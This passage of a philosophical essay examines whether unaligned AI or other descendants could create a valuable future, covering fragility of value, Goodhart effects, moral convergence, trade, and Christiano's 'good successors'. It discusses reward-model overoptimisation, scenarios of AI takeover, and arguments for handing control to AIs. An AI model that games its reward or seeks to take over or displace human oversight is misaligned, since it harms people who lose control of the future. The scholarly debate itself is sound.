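Yudkowsky expects some readers to call this bigotry. He replies that he would be glad to see a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures he can't share and whose life stories he could never follow, and that this is "what the Future looks like if things go right". He would presumably welcome Forty. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with him, hopes we will make conscious machines with joys unlike ours and befriend them. He wants our children to hold values that would astonish him, and would even like us to trade with ant-like aliens who would kill us if they could. He thinks it would be a tragedy if humanity never built minds far cleverer than its own.

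But neither of them thinks such a future will arrive if we stand aside. The wish for a varied and surprising universe is a human value, and if no powerful mind shares it, nothing will work to bring that universe about.

Yudkowsky argues that a mind can succeed without disliking repetition, because curiosity is useful only up to a point. Suppose you had to eat in the same town every night for a million years. The efficient plan is to try new restaurants until the chance of finding a better one no longer makes up for the bad meals, and then go back to the best one forever. A human would get sick of that restaurant, because evolution gave us a desire for novelty for its own sake, which most possible minds would lack.

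A very intelligent machine would not necessarily notice that its goals were worthless, because it would have to judge them by the goals it already had. If we proposed that a paperclip-making machine care about music instead, it would judge the change by how many paperclips it would produce.

These replies show that a powerful mind need not have good values, but not that our descendants will lack them. Many kinds of descendant, especially uploads, would start out sharing much of what we care about. Soares himself expects evolved aliens to have more in common with us than a carelessly made AI would, and guesses that their civilisations would on average be much better than an empty universe.

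He is gloomier about machines partly because he doubts that they would feel anything. His off-the-cuff estimate is a 90 per cent chance that, if we made hundreds of superintelligent AIs at random, fewer than one in a hundred would be conscious. Barnett suspects the opposite, which may largely explain why he is less worried about unaligned AI.

### When close agreement breaks down

*Value is Fragile* mostly states its conclusion, and Yudkowsky says that a full defence would include about three-quarters of his earlier blog posts. Carlsmith has looked for a more formal argument, and the closest he has found is extremal Goodhart. The name comes from Goodhart's law, whose popular form is that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

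This can happen in several ways. *New paper* (2018), from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky founded, uses basketball as an example. Tall people tend to play better, but a random seven-footer would probably not be as good as the best player, who at the time was only 6 feet 3. Picking players by height therefore selects some who are good and some who are merely tall. This effect, called regressional Goodhart, happens with every imperfect measure. In extremal Goodhart, the connection between height and ability fails outside the usual range. For example, Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8 feet 11, needed leg braces to walk.

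To apply this to descendants, we can treat their values as a proxy for what is truly valuable, which we can assume for now is what we would value on reflection. Their values agree with ours in familiar cases, such as preferring to cure a disease rather than spread it. But with the power to rearrange whole galaxies, they can choose among far more options, and their favourite may be one on which their values and ours no longer agree. Carlsmith's worry is that, in that case, being best by slightly wrong values is no evidence of an option's true worth. We should expect it to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which would be mostly dust.

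Whether this would happen depends on the kind of error in the proxy. Suppose we score every option by the proxy and by true value, both sets of scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is 0.9, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* includes the formula for this case, which multiplies the proxy score by the correlation. An option six standard deviations above average on the proxy, which is about one in a billion, has an expected true value of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 standard deviations above average. Choosing by true value would have given us 6, so we lose a tenth of the gain. Even a correlation of 0.5 would leave us with 3. If our descendants' values were wrong in this way, small errors would not destroy most of the value.

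Now suppose that the proxy is exactly right about nearly every option, but overrates one option in a million by ten standard deviations. The correlation is now above 0.9999. If we accept only options above a certain proxy score, and pick one of those at random, this is what we can expect:

| Lowest proxy score accepted | Options per billion that deserve it | Overrated options per billion | Expected true value |
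|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,350,000 | 1,000 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 31,700 | 1,000 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 287 | 1,000 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

Being choosier increases the expected gain up to a score of 4. By a score of 6, nearly every option we accept is a mistake and the expected gain is close to zero. The better proxy has given a far worse result. Someone who tested it only at scores of 3 and 4 would have had no warning of this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) also emphasises this feature of extremal Goodhart.

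For simplicity, the table allows only one size of mistake, so true value would start to rise again if we demanded scores well above 10. If the error is heavy-tailed, the chance of a mistake falls only slowly as its size increases, so higher scores can still come from even larger mistakes. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* shows that the expected gain then falls toward zero as we select harder, provided that the error is independent of true value and its tail is heavier than that of true value by a wide enough margin.

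That result is about regressional Goodhart, and the independence it assumes is unlikely to hold for descendants. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives the example of smiles. Today, a smiling face usually belongs to a happy person. In a world with far more models of faces than people, a smile would not be evidence of happiness. A mind that wanted smiles might build that world because models are easier to make than people, so its error would not be random noise.

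Even light-tailed errors can be ruinous when they depend on an option's true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes a proxy that is exactly right about very good and very bad options but unreliable about middling ones. If we accept only options with extremely high scores, almost all of them will be middling options whose scores were raised by error, so true value stays within one standard deviation of average. If the proxy were just as unreliable about the best options, true value would keep rising as we raised the required score.

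Selecting on a proxy can also make outcomes worse than average. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct a case in which the least valuable options have the largest errors, so selecting harder on the proxy drives true value to its minimum. In a worst case from *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), expected value falls without limit even though the proxy's errors average zero.

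Some evidence from AI training suggests that a proxy can fail like this in practice. Developers often train a system to please a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an answer. *Catastrophic Goodhart* reports that when Gao and colleagues pushed the scores from small reward models high enough in a 2023 study, the true quality of the answers fell. The reward models that the later paper examined had light-tailed errors, so it suggests that the errors depended on quality. The table above shows that even rare mistakes can be ruinous, so the problem could remain even if larger reward models make fewer of them.

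People also disagree about how bad it would be to lose the whole gain. Another commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objects that ending up no better off than if we hadn't optimised isn't a catastrophe, since that is where we started. A co-author replies that it depends on what "average" means. A random action by a system that can do little leaves the world much as it was, but a superintelligence acting at random might put the world irreversibly into a random state.

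We still don't know which kind of error our descendants would make, because we can't score every possible arrangement of a galaxy and compare our scores with theirs. But the mathematics shows that agreement in ordinary life is poor evidence either way. Someone who shares 90 per cent of our opinions might build a future almost as good as the one we would build, while someone who shares 99.99 per cent might build a worthless one.

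### Value as a product

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse give a simpler explanation of how one flaw could ruin a future. They suggest that a future's value may be the product of several factors rather than their sum. These factors might include how well digital minds fare, how many people exist and how varied their lives are.

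Suppose we score a future between 0 and 1 on each of five factors. A future that scores one half on all five gets 50 per cent if we average the scores, but about 3 per cent if we multiply them. A future that scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has an average of 82 per cent but a product of 10 per cent. If the fifth score is 0, the product is 0, as in Yudkowsky's example of a world with everything except consciousness.

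In MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy model, each factor is equally likely to have any score between 0 and 1. With five factors, the expected value of the future is again about 3 per cent. Three-quarters of all futures get less than 3.5 per cent, and half get less than 1 per cent. They compare this to a person with good friends, plenty of money and a job they love, whose severe depression spoils much of what these would otherwise have given them.

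The size of the loss depends on modelling choices that nobody knows how to make. If we split the same considerations into ten factors instead of five, the expected value falls from 3 per cent to 0.1 per cent, though nothing about the future has changed. The model also treats the factors as independent, but a civilisation that cares about truth may be more likely to treat its digital minds well. If all five factors always had the same score, the expected value would be about 17 per cent. It is also not obvious that every factor should be multiplied. Consciousness plausibly should be, because happiness is impossible without it. But a million happy people's lives still seem to have a good deal of value if they are identical, even if variety would be better.

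Multiplying the factors also clarifies Katja Grace's doubt about Yudkowsky's examples. According to Carlsmith, she points out that they are very particular ways of being slightly different from us. Each of the minds lacks one value entirely, whereas most people who differ slightly from us care about the same things in slightly different proportions. Someone who scores 0.9 on all five factors produces a future worth 59 per cent of the best one, while someone who scores 1 on four factors and 0 on the fifth produces one worth nothing. Both differ slightly from us, in a sense, but only the second supports the claim that value is fragile.

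Yudkowsky also makes the broader claim. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, he says that if we had an exact, thousand-byte description of worthwhile happiness and began to alter it, the value of what an AI made from it would fall rapidly. Human values survive a lot of distortion, though, since each of us learned them from people who expressed them badly and didn't entirely agree. His claim may be true of computer code, where one wrong character can stop a program from running. We don't know whether human values would survive a mind that looks for the one arrangement of matter that best fits its version of them.

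### Which moral views are hard to satisfy

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a future a eutopia if it has at least 90 per cent of the value of the best one we could realistically achieve, and "mostly great" if it has at least half. To say that a future has 3 per cent of the value it could have had, we need a way to measure value, and they use gambles. A eutopia is more than twice as good as another future if a coin toss between the eutopia and early extinction would be better than having the other future for certain.

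MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that, on most plausible moral views, even a "common-sense utopia" could fall far short of what is possible. In this utopia, a hundred billion people are free, peaceful and wonderfully happy, and there is hardly any suffering among animals or machines. They admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious. Suppose that everyone in 2400 lives as well as Ines, the woman whose edited genes will let her live to two hundred. Many people would refuse to give up that world for a coin toss between a far better one (eutopia) and nothing at all, which implies that they think it has at least half the value of eutopia.

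They call a moral view fussy if it counts mostly great futures as very unlikely, say less than 1 per cent, unless people make a serious effort to bring about the best outcome. Whether a view is fussy depends largely on how it adds up value on a very large scale:

| View | What a mostly great future needs | Fussy? |
|---|---|---|
| Value rises in step with resources, with no upper limit | Most of the reachable galaxies, in almost the best possible use | Yes |
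| The value of the whole universe has an upper limit | Much the same | Yes |
| What humanity adds has a low limit, and goods and bads count separately | Almost no bads anywhere | Yes |
| What humanity adds has a low limit, and only the balance of good over bad counts | A moderate surplus of good | No |

On the first view, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would have one 20-billionth of the value available, since MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that we could reach 20 billion galaxies. Using all the galaxies wouldn't be enough either, because they expect the best uses of matter and energy to be much better than nearly all the others, as the best experiences in a human life seem to be. The second view gives almost the same answers in practice, because the universe is probably so large that our efforts would change its total value very little, and a curve is nearly straight over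 a small enough stretch.

The third view is also hard to satisfy, even though a happy civilisation around a single star could already be halfway to the limit for goods. If our descendants filled the about 10²² stars within reach with flourishing, but also created one star's worth of misery, that misery would take them halfway to the corresponding limit for bads, and the future would no longer be mostly great. Only the last view is easy to satisfy, and it has an odd consequence. A million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by enough happy galaxies, would be worth no more than extinction, but adding one happy solar system would make the whole future mostly great.

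Fussiness is a weaker claim than it sounds. On the first view, the splendid society in the Milky Way has only a 20-billionth of the available value, but it might contain trillions of people with wonderful lives, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such a future would be wonderful in absolute terms. Yudkowsky's claim that most futures would be dull and pointless doesn't follow from fussiness. Someone could agree that alien descendants would miss nearly all the value they could have had and still be very glad that they existed.

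On a fussy view, most human futures are flawed too, so the view alone gives no reason to prefer human descendants to alien ones. That depends on how much value we could expect from each. If humans could expect to reach 3 per cent of the value of the best future and unaligned AIs 0.03 per cent, getting a human future instead of an AI one would matter about a hundred times more than getting an AI future instead of extinction. If both could expect 3 per cent, fragility would give us no reason to care which we got. Continuity with our values might even be a flaw, since MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of possible mistakes includes holding on to early twenty-first-century values and missing the progress that further reflection would have brought.

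### Whether everyone else is a paperclip-maker

In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith asks how many humans' values the argument also rules out. Extremal Goodhart sets no threshold for how much two sets of values must differ before optimizing hard for one gives bad results by the other. Some of his friends see nothing wrong with repeating a perfect experience forever, or with living in a machine that gives people pleasant illusions, though Yudkowsky thinks both futures are worthless. If these friends would still see nothing wrong with them after careful reflection, Yudkowsky ought to fear them as he fears a paperclip maximizer.

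People with even closer views might still want very different futures. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians want only as little suffering as possible. They agree about most practical questions, but given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would empty it of sentient life. Carlsmith suggests that the classical utilitarians might then split over which state is the best pleasure, and that each faction would think the others were wasting the galaxies.

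He quotes the essayist Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco area. All the lines follow the same route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which one you take. Beyond West Oakland, the Red Line and the Green Line end up on opposite sides of the map. Likewise, nearly every moral theory implies that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor. Followed to the extreme, utilitarianism might require filling the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious morality might require singing hymns all day inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

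Careful thought might not make people's values converge again. Soares expects the first powerful AIs to be tangles of conflicting impulses, and thinks small details will determine how they resolve those conflicts. Yudkowsky and Soares think nothing in the world corrects a mind's values the way a collapsing bridge corrects its false beliefs about bridges. Carlsmith replies that human minds are tangles too, so if this makes an AI's reflection unpredictable, it should make ours unpredictable as well.

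The argument applies even to your own future self. Reading a book, falling in love or having indigestion might shift your values a little for no good reason, and by this argument you should then expect your later self to waste the universe. You could trust only your present self with the future. Carlsmith calls this a deeper atheism because it leaves you with no faith in anyone else. He doesn't accept it, and he says Yudkowsky doesn't either.

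An absurd conclusion doesn't show which premise is false, and a believer could accept it. But almost everyone who fears alien successors is less afraid of letting their neighbours influence the future, so they must think something makes the human case safer. Hanson expects our descendants' values to drift a long way even without machines, so he could fairly ask them what that is.

### What might make the human case safer

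Perhaps people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet properly defended.

Many desires may also be easy to satisfy. People mostly want good things for themselves, their families and their communities, and one planet could provide all of that. They might then use the other galaxies for more generous ends. But Carlsmith points out that if limited desires make humans safe, we might be able to give AIs limited desires too. The lake-diggers would be much less frightening if a thousand perfect lakes were enough for them. They would still let a child drown to save one of those lakes, but they would have no reason to turn every other planet into more lakes.

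Differences between people's values might also be harmless. If they resemble the bell-curve errors above, another person's ideal future could be nearly as good as our own. Carlsmith thinks that a great many humans, even with complete control of the future, would create something far better than paperclips. If he is right, a good future doesn't require an exact match with our values, but we still need to know how much values can differ before most of the worth is lost. A newly uploaded person's values are presumably close enough. An AI that learned from human writing might also have values close enough to ours, or it might only sound as if it did.

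Much of the danger also depends on the assumption that one mind will control everything and push its values to the limit. We have never had to find out what our neighbours would do with that much power, because laws, rivals and the need to cooperate restrain them. Carlsmith therefore thinks the problem of alien values is partly about the balance of power. He doubts that a balance would be enough on its own, since a universe shared between minds that want staples and minds that want thumb-tacks might be hardly better than one full of paperclips. Minds with good values would also need enough power to protect those values, though they wouldn't need to control everything.

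A commenter under Carlsmith's essay makes a related point about population growth. Each new person has slightly different values from yours and reduces your share of power. If that were bad for you, you should prefer a world of 800 million people to one of 8 billion. The commenter doubts that the smaller world would be better, because other people are useful even when they want different things. This is reassuring about newcomers who trade and keep the peace, but much less so about any who could take what they want without trading, and Yudkowsky expects AIs to be that powerful.

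### Futures worse than nothing

A universe of paperclips with nobody in it would be a terrible waste, but nobody would be suffering. Some futures would be worse, and our descendants could create one through indifference, without being cruel.

Suppose the moon-keeper finds that the most efficient way to hold its moons at the right temperatures is to run a trillion small minds, each of which feels pain whenever a moon gets too warm. It has nothing against these minds, but it wants only the pattern of temperatures, so it has no reason to use resources to make them comfortable. In the terms used above, the moon-keeper's error depends on true value, because the harder it pursues its goal, the more suffering it causes.

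Few people who eat chicken want the birds to suffer, but MacAskill and Moorhouse say that tens of billions of farmed animals lead miserable lives every year. They think this suffering may outweigh most or all of the improvement in human well-being over recent centuries. They also worry that people will treat digital minds as software that owners can use as they like. There could be vastly more digital minds than farm animals, so even a society that shared nearly all of our values might cause more suffering than it prevented.

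The model of value as a product leaves out futures worse than extinction, because numbers between 0 and 1 never multiply to give a negative number. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and the best future 100. If a successor has a 90 per cent chance of filling the universe with lifeless machinery, worth 0, and a 10 per cent chance of running a vast population of suffering workers, worth −50, its expected value is −5. We should then prefer extinction, even though the successor would probably do no harm after taking over. If the suffering were only a tenth as bad, a 1 per cent chance of a future worth 50 would offset it.

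Nobody knows the real chances. They depend partly on whether unconscious workers would be cheaper than conscious ones, and on whether pleasure would motivate conscious workers as well as pain does.

Values close to ours may carry a greater risk of suffering than wholly alien values. Soares expects both the best and the worst futures that non-human minds create to come from conscious aliens, because the more their concerns overlap with ours, the more likely they are to produce both the things we value and the things we want to avoid. A mind that wants cities full of conscious people but doesn't particularly object to their pain will create beings who can be hurt, while a mind that wants only lifeless moons may never do so. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering might therefore choose the more alien mind.

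Suffering that comes from indifference is at least cheap to prevent. The moon-keeper doesn't value its workers' pain, so if painless workers cost it 1 per cent more, anyone who could pay the difference could persuade it to switch.

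## Which values descendants would need to share with us

Paying the moon-keeper to use workers that feel no pain would prevent suffering without changing what the moon-keeper wants. A good future might therefore need less agreement about values than Yudkowsky thinks. It would still need some, because bargaining only works with minds that keep their promises, and someone has to care about pain to pay for preventing it.

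People give four answers to the question of what our descendants would need to share with us. Some want descendants to keep our specific values, such as love, fairness and the relief of suffering. Others would be satisfied if descendants examined their values as carefully as we would like to examine ours, whatever values they ended up with. A third group asks for less, wanting descendants to cooperate with minds that want other things. Those who ask for the least want only a few general traits, such as consciousness and curiosity.

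### Keeping what we value now

Human values include some that nobody should want to pass on. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad doubt that human preferences are the right target for AI at all, and point out that some humans are sociopaths and sadists.

Even if most people agree on much of what matters, they may still want very different futures. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people with very different outlooks all want health, wealth and freedom, and that many moral disagreements are really about facts. But health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them and still disagree about what to use them for, as classical and negative utilitarians do.

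Some agreement also comes from outside pressure. In 1890 the president of the Mormon Church announced a divine revelation against polygamy after intense pressure from the US government to end it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Descendants scattered across many galaxies might be under much less pressure to agree.

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that people have done very little moral reflection so far, and compare them to walkers who have just set out from the same spot. Two walkers whose directions differ by ten degrees will be less than two metres apart after ten metres, but more than 17 miles apart after a hundred miles.

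The causes of moral progress may not last, so past progress may not show that everyone's values are converging. Liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies, and this advantage would disappear once human labour had no economic value. Many reforms also happened because the people who had been wronged protested, but chickens can't protest, and designers could make digital minds that never complain. On some moral views, recent history has even been a decline. If American women had gone on having at least four children each, the United States would now have more than a billion people, and a total utilitarian might well regret that the additional people never existed.

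Descendants who kept exactly our present values would also keep our mistakes. Most people who want descendants to share the content of our values therefore mean the values we would hold after reflection. That standard is much clearer if everyone would reach the same values by reflecting.

### If there are moral truths to find

Moral realists think that people who reason well enough would come to share the same values, because some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, a descendant whose values horrify us may have noticed something we missed, as abolitionists noticed something about slavery that Aristotle did not. In that case its values would be a corrected version of ours, and it would be foolish to make our descendants keep our ethics, just as it would be foolish to make them keep our physics.

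A strange moral view could also be a mistake. It would be more credible if minds that began with very different values had reached it independently. Agreement among a thousand AIs trained on the same human writing would add little credibility, since they would share a starting point.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people with power would come to hold the right moral view and act on it, even if moral realism is true and conditions are good. People would have to want whatever is best, but most of us want particular things. A woman who helps the poor because she thinks it is best might carry on after learning that something else was better. The moral truth might also seem so weird, even alien, that few people would want to act on it.

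Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is right necessarily gives you some desire to do it. If it does, people who like their present lives have a reason to avoid finding out what is right. If it doesn't, a whole civilisation could discover what is right and ignore it. Something like both problems already happens with charity. Some people don't want to hear how much they ought to give, and others agree that they should give more but don't.

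Superintelligent advisers might not change this. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and other people could do the same. A conclusion that takes a million years of thought to reach could also be very hard to explain. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare it to telling a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC why online privacy matters. And people might not act on a conclusion even if they suspected they would eventually reach it. For example, if you suspected that you would eventually see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present.

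If human attachments stop us from acting on moral truths, a mind without those attachments might act better. A moral realist therefore has some reason to welcome successors who are less like us, provided they care about what is right. But without our attachments, they might not care about what is right.

### If there are none

Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths of this kind. On the simplest version of their view, one future is better than another, as far as you are concerned, if you prefer it. Descendants would then have the right values only if they shared your present preferences, and they can't share everyone's. On a more sophisticated version, the better future is the one you would prefer after ideal reflection.

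But when reflecting, you would still have to decide whether to trust your first intuitions or give them up for a simpler theory, what to do when two of your values conflict, and how far from your present views you were willing to end up. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why different people would settle all these questions the same way.

Suppose the ideal future depends on thirty separate questions, and any two people have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing about each one after reflection. They will agree about all thirty only 4 per cent of the time. If a single wrong answer destroys most of the value, as the fragility of value implies, then almost everyone will find other people's ideal futures nearly worthless. But if each wrong answer removes only a thirtieth of the value, someone else's ideal future will on average be nine-tenths as good for a person as their own.

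MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that, on reflection, either hardly any minds would converge on the same values or many different kinds would. Many people who fear alien successors assume that humans would come to agree with one another while AIs and aliens would not, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is less likely than it sounds. Shared human preferences are too vague to lead everybody to the same narrow set of values, and anything else that did, such as the strength of the arguments or the nature of good experiences, should influence AIs and aliens too.

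If this argument is right, human descendants have less of an advantage than most of us suppose. But the argument is about agreeing almost exactly. Two humans might never agree that closely and still have values far closer to each other's than to the moon-keeper's, which would matter a great deal if small disagreements did little harm.

MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend acting mainly as if broad convergence is possible, even to someone who expects none and might conclude that she should seize as much power as possible. Suppose she has a billionth of all power and, without convergence, the future will achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if she controlled everything. Multiplying her power by a hundred might raise that to a millionth. If many minds do converge, and a surviving civilisation can expect to achieve 10 per cent of the possible value, she could add a millionth by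 raising the chance of survival by one in a hundred thousand. They think a person who devoted her life to this could do more than that.

### Passing on a way of thinking

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that we should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think philosophically and change their values as a result, once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. This approach is attractive because we wouldn't have to settle ethics before building them.

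But the same way of reasoning can lead to different results if it starts from different values. Suppose a human and a lake-digger both settle every conflict between two values by giving up the weaker one. The human would sacrifice perfect lakes to save drowning children, while the lake-digger would let the children drown to keep the lakes perfect. If good reasoning leads to the moral truth from any starting point, a shared method would be enough. Otherwise, descendants would also need to begin with values something like ours, which is a good reason to want the AIs aligned before they start reflecting.

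### Bargains and threats

People who never agree can still make bargains that both sides think improve the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse believe this is the most likely way to get most of the value the future could have. For example, if Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie no longer littering. On a larger scale, people with ordinary tastes might keep the Milky Way for happy human societies and let total utilitarians have all the other galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted, even if one had begun with far less power than the other.

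Sometimes both sides can use the same resources. Suppose one group cares only about bliss, another cares only about wisdom, and each controls half the galaxies. If they keep to themselves, each gets half of what it could have. If they instead fill every galaxy with people who are blissful and wise, and combining the two reduces each by a tenth, both groups get 90 per cent.

It can be easier to trade with someone whose values are further from your own. If Annie and Bob worship different gods, they may compete for every temple, while Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment, can make a deal with either of them. Similarly, the moon-keeper might be easier to satisfy than a mind that wanted to use every galaxy for a kind of happiness slightly different from the one we prefer.

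Bargaining is less promising between people who always want more resources and have very particular uses for them. A compromise might give each of them little more than they could get from their own share. The result would then depend on how many resources people with good values controlled before trading began. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that people with good values would be about ten times as common among those with unlimited wants as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand had good values, then about one in a hundred of those with unlimited wants would.

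The behaviour of today's rich is little evidence that people will become generous once they have all they want for themselves. Billionaires have about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return. Some very rich people in the future might want to collect galaxies.

Minds that can bargain can also make threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She threatens to mistreat many animals unless he gives her resources, which she will use for things he thinks worthless. Whether or not Bob gives in, he would have preferred a world without Alice. Now suppose people use 99 per cent of all resources well and 1 per cent to carry out threats. If each unit used for threats does a hundred times as much harm as a unit used well does good, the total value is 99 − 100 = −1, which is slightly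 worse than an empty universe.

People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse would like to prevent this, but they are not sure that everyone would accept a legal system that banned threats, or that such a system would last.

Trade also requires somebody with good values and something to offer. If only a few people or machines have power, there may be nobody like that among them. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if we survive, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. The arguments about convergence and trade have raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent.

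### Christiano's good successors

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs we should be content to leave the universe to. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 100, a good successor must be worth at least 90.

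*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a later discussion of Christiano's argument, begins with his distinction between an AI that wants good things and an AI that can suffer. We should not mistreat an AI that can suffer, but it might still do something terrible or pointless with the galaxies. Christiano fears that compassionate people will confuse the two. Companies will be able to design AIs to win our sympathy, and one with PepsiCo's goals might seem more human than humans do. Anyone who wanted to keep it from power would look like a moral monster. He also worries about the opposite mistake, since humans can be terrible to creatures that deserve sympathy.

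Barnett replies in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that even an AI with PepsiCo's goals could be conscious, like his contented paperclip-makers. Christiano could accept this and still doubt that maximising profit is close to the best use of the universe.

Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors, partly because of the golden rule. He wants to help people in extreme poverty, who can do little for him in return, because he would want their help if their situations were reversed. He would also hesitate to let the people of Earth harm the people of Alpha Centauri for their own benefit. Our relationship with an unaligned AI might be similar, since we have the power only because we got here first. If we couldn't align AI without a serious risk of extinction, a good citizen of the universe might hand over control to something completely alien. Christiano would find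 this argument very persuasive if the AI were drawn from the same range of possible civilisations as we are. Real AIs probably differ from us in other ways, so he is much less sure about them.

His stranger argument involves an AI that really would come from the same range. Suppose we simulated the Earth on a computer and restarted the simulation until evolution produced a civilisation. When that civilisation was slightly less advanced than ours, we would show its inhabitants the real world and let them take over. If every civilisation did this, each would lose its own world and gain another's, and none would have to risk extinction by trying to align an AI.

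But selfish civilisations would keep their own worlds and also receive others'. Suppose there are 100 civilisations with one world each, and 80 of them are generous. If those 80 give their worlds to civilisations chosen at random, about 16 of the worlds will go to selfish civilisations, which will also still have their own 20.

Christiano's solution is to test the simulated civilisation first and hand over control only if it would do the same for others. It would also have to choose carefully, because a civilisation that gave its world to anyone would end up helping selfish ones. If only one civilisation in ten passed the test, we would need to run about ten simulations. We might even have a selfish reason to be generous, because we may be in a simulation ourselves, with somebody testing us.

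Christiano admits that all this is crazy and that nobody could practically build an AI this way. The thought experiment still suggests that the details of a civilisation may not matter very much. He doubts, for example, that a civilisation's future would be worth less just because its planet was 10 per cent smaller than ours. But its inhabitants would share something important with us, because they would have evolved, as we did, and shown that they were generous. The argument gives us little reason to trust a mind that had done neither.

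He would still much rather build an aligned AI, because that keeps the choice open. Suppose we think a certain successor has an 80 per cent chance of creating a future worth 100 and a 20 per cent chance of creating one worth nothing. Handing over control now has an expected value of 80. If we instead build an aligned AI, find out whether the successor is good, and have an alternative worth 90 if it isn't, the expected value is 98. Even with a 10 per cent risk of extinction before we decide, it is about 88. This advantage depends on people using the extra time to reflect.

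Christiano treats an unaligned good successor as a fallback in case alignment is too hard. He roughly guessed that what unaligned AIs did for their own ends would make up for a quarter of the value we lost by failing to align them. He thought more work on the question could lower this estimate to zero or raise it above 90 per cent.

### Neighbours who like paperclips

Being willing to cooperate with descendants also places demands on us. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith says we should try to be creatures that aliens would not dread creating. He thinks we should be better than Clippy, the imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips, both in what we want and in how we treat those who want something else.

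He distinguishes between two fears about such an AI. It might kill us and take our property, or it might gain power and use the universe for something worthless. Human law and morality offer a lot of guidance on killing and theft, but much less on the second fear. To show this, he imagines a group of people who have loved paperclips since the 1960s. They are kind, obey the law and fill their garages with neatly sorted boxes of paperclips. Most liberals would say that this is their own business, like collecting stamps or listening to noise music.

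Suppose a group of paperclip-lovers works harder and more cleverly than everyone else. Its members grow rich through honest trade, which makes others richer too, and become the most powerful people on Earth. They never hurt anyone, and they leave everyone else plenty of space for their own projects, but they turn most of the universe into paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but he doesn't think it would wrong us as murder or theft would, because distant galaxies don't belong to us. We could compete with the group for those galaxies, but we would not be justified in attacking its members as if they were invaders.

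Like Clippy, utilitarians could have a reason to replace us with something more efficient. Carlsmith thinks a decent person gives some weight to what others want simply because they want it. He doesn't think we should give weight to every wish, since a sadist's wishes are evil. A right to privacy also shouldn't let anyone torture children or digital minds at home.

Carlsmith would extend this decency to AIs. Yudkowsky once proposed that a very powerful AI should do what all of humanity would want on reflection. He argued that its programmers should not just impose their own values, for reasons such as fairness. Carlsmith thinks the same reasons would support giving a say to any AIs who already lived among us and whose interests mattered morally. If having different values were enough reason to exclude these AIs, it could be enough to exclude many humans too.

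This makes cooperation a good test of whether we can live with our descendants and how we may treat them. It is a much weaker test of whether the future will be good, because the paperclip-lovers pass it easily.

### A short list of traits

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander tries to describe successors he would be comfortable with. In his optimistic story, AIs and cyborgs spread through the galaxy and remember us fondly. Their art means no more to us than *Ulysses* would to a caveman, but it is still art, and they still have factions, monuments and philosophical questions. In his pessimistic story, a paperclip-maker without consciousness kills everyone and destroys the records of human history to use their atoms.

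He expects an outcome between the two, so he lists what would bring it closer to the first. He wants successors to be conscious and to exist as separate individuals, and he hopes they will have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. He would also be more willing to accept them if they didn't take over by force.

Some of these traits might appear without anybody intending it, since even an AI that only wants to make paperclips has to study physics. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people who want something only as a means usually produce less of it than people who want it for its own sake. Someone who reads to be well informed, for example, will own fewer books than someone who wants to own as many as possible. Alexander thinks that art may come largely from a drive to show off to other individuals, and that music may be a by-product of how our brains happen to work, so an AI could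 easily lack both.

Alexander also doubts that we could preserve our traits by merging with AI. Surgeons could implant swords in people's arms, but nobody wants that, and rewiring a whole brain would be far harder. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, teams of grandmasters and programs could beat programs alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects merged minds to fall behind pure AIs in the same way.

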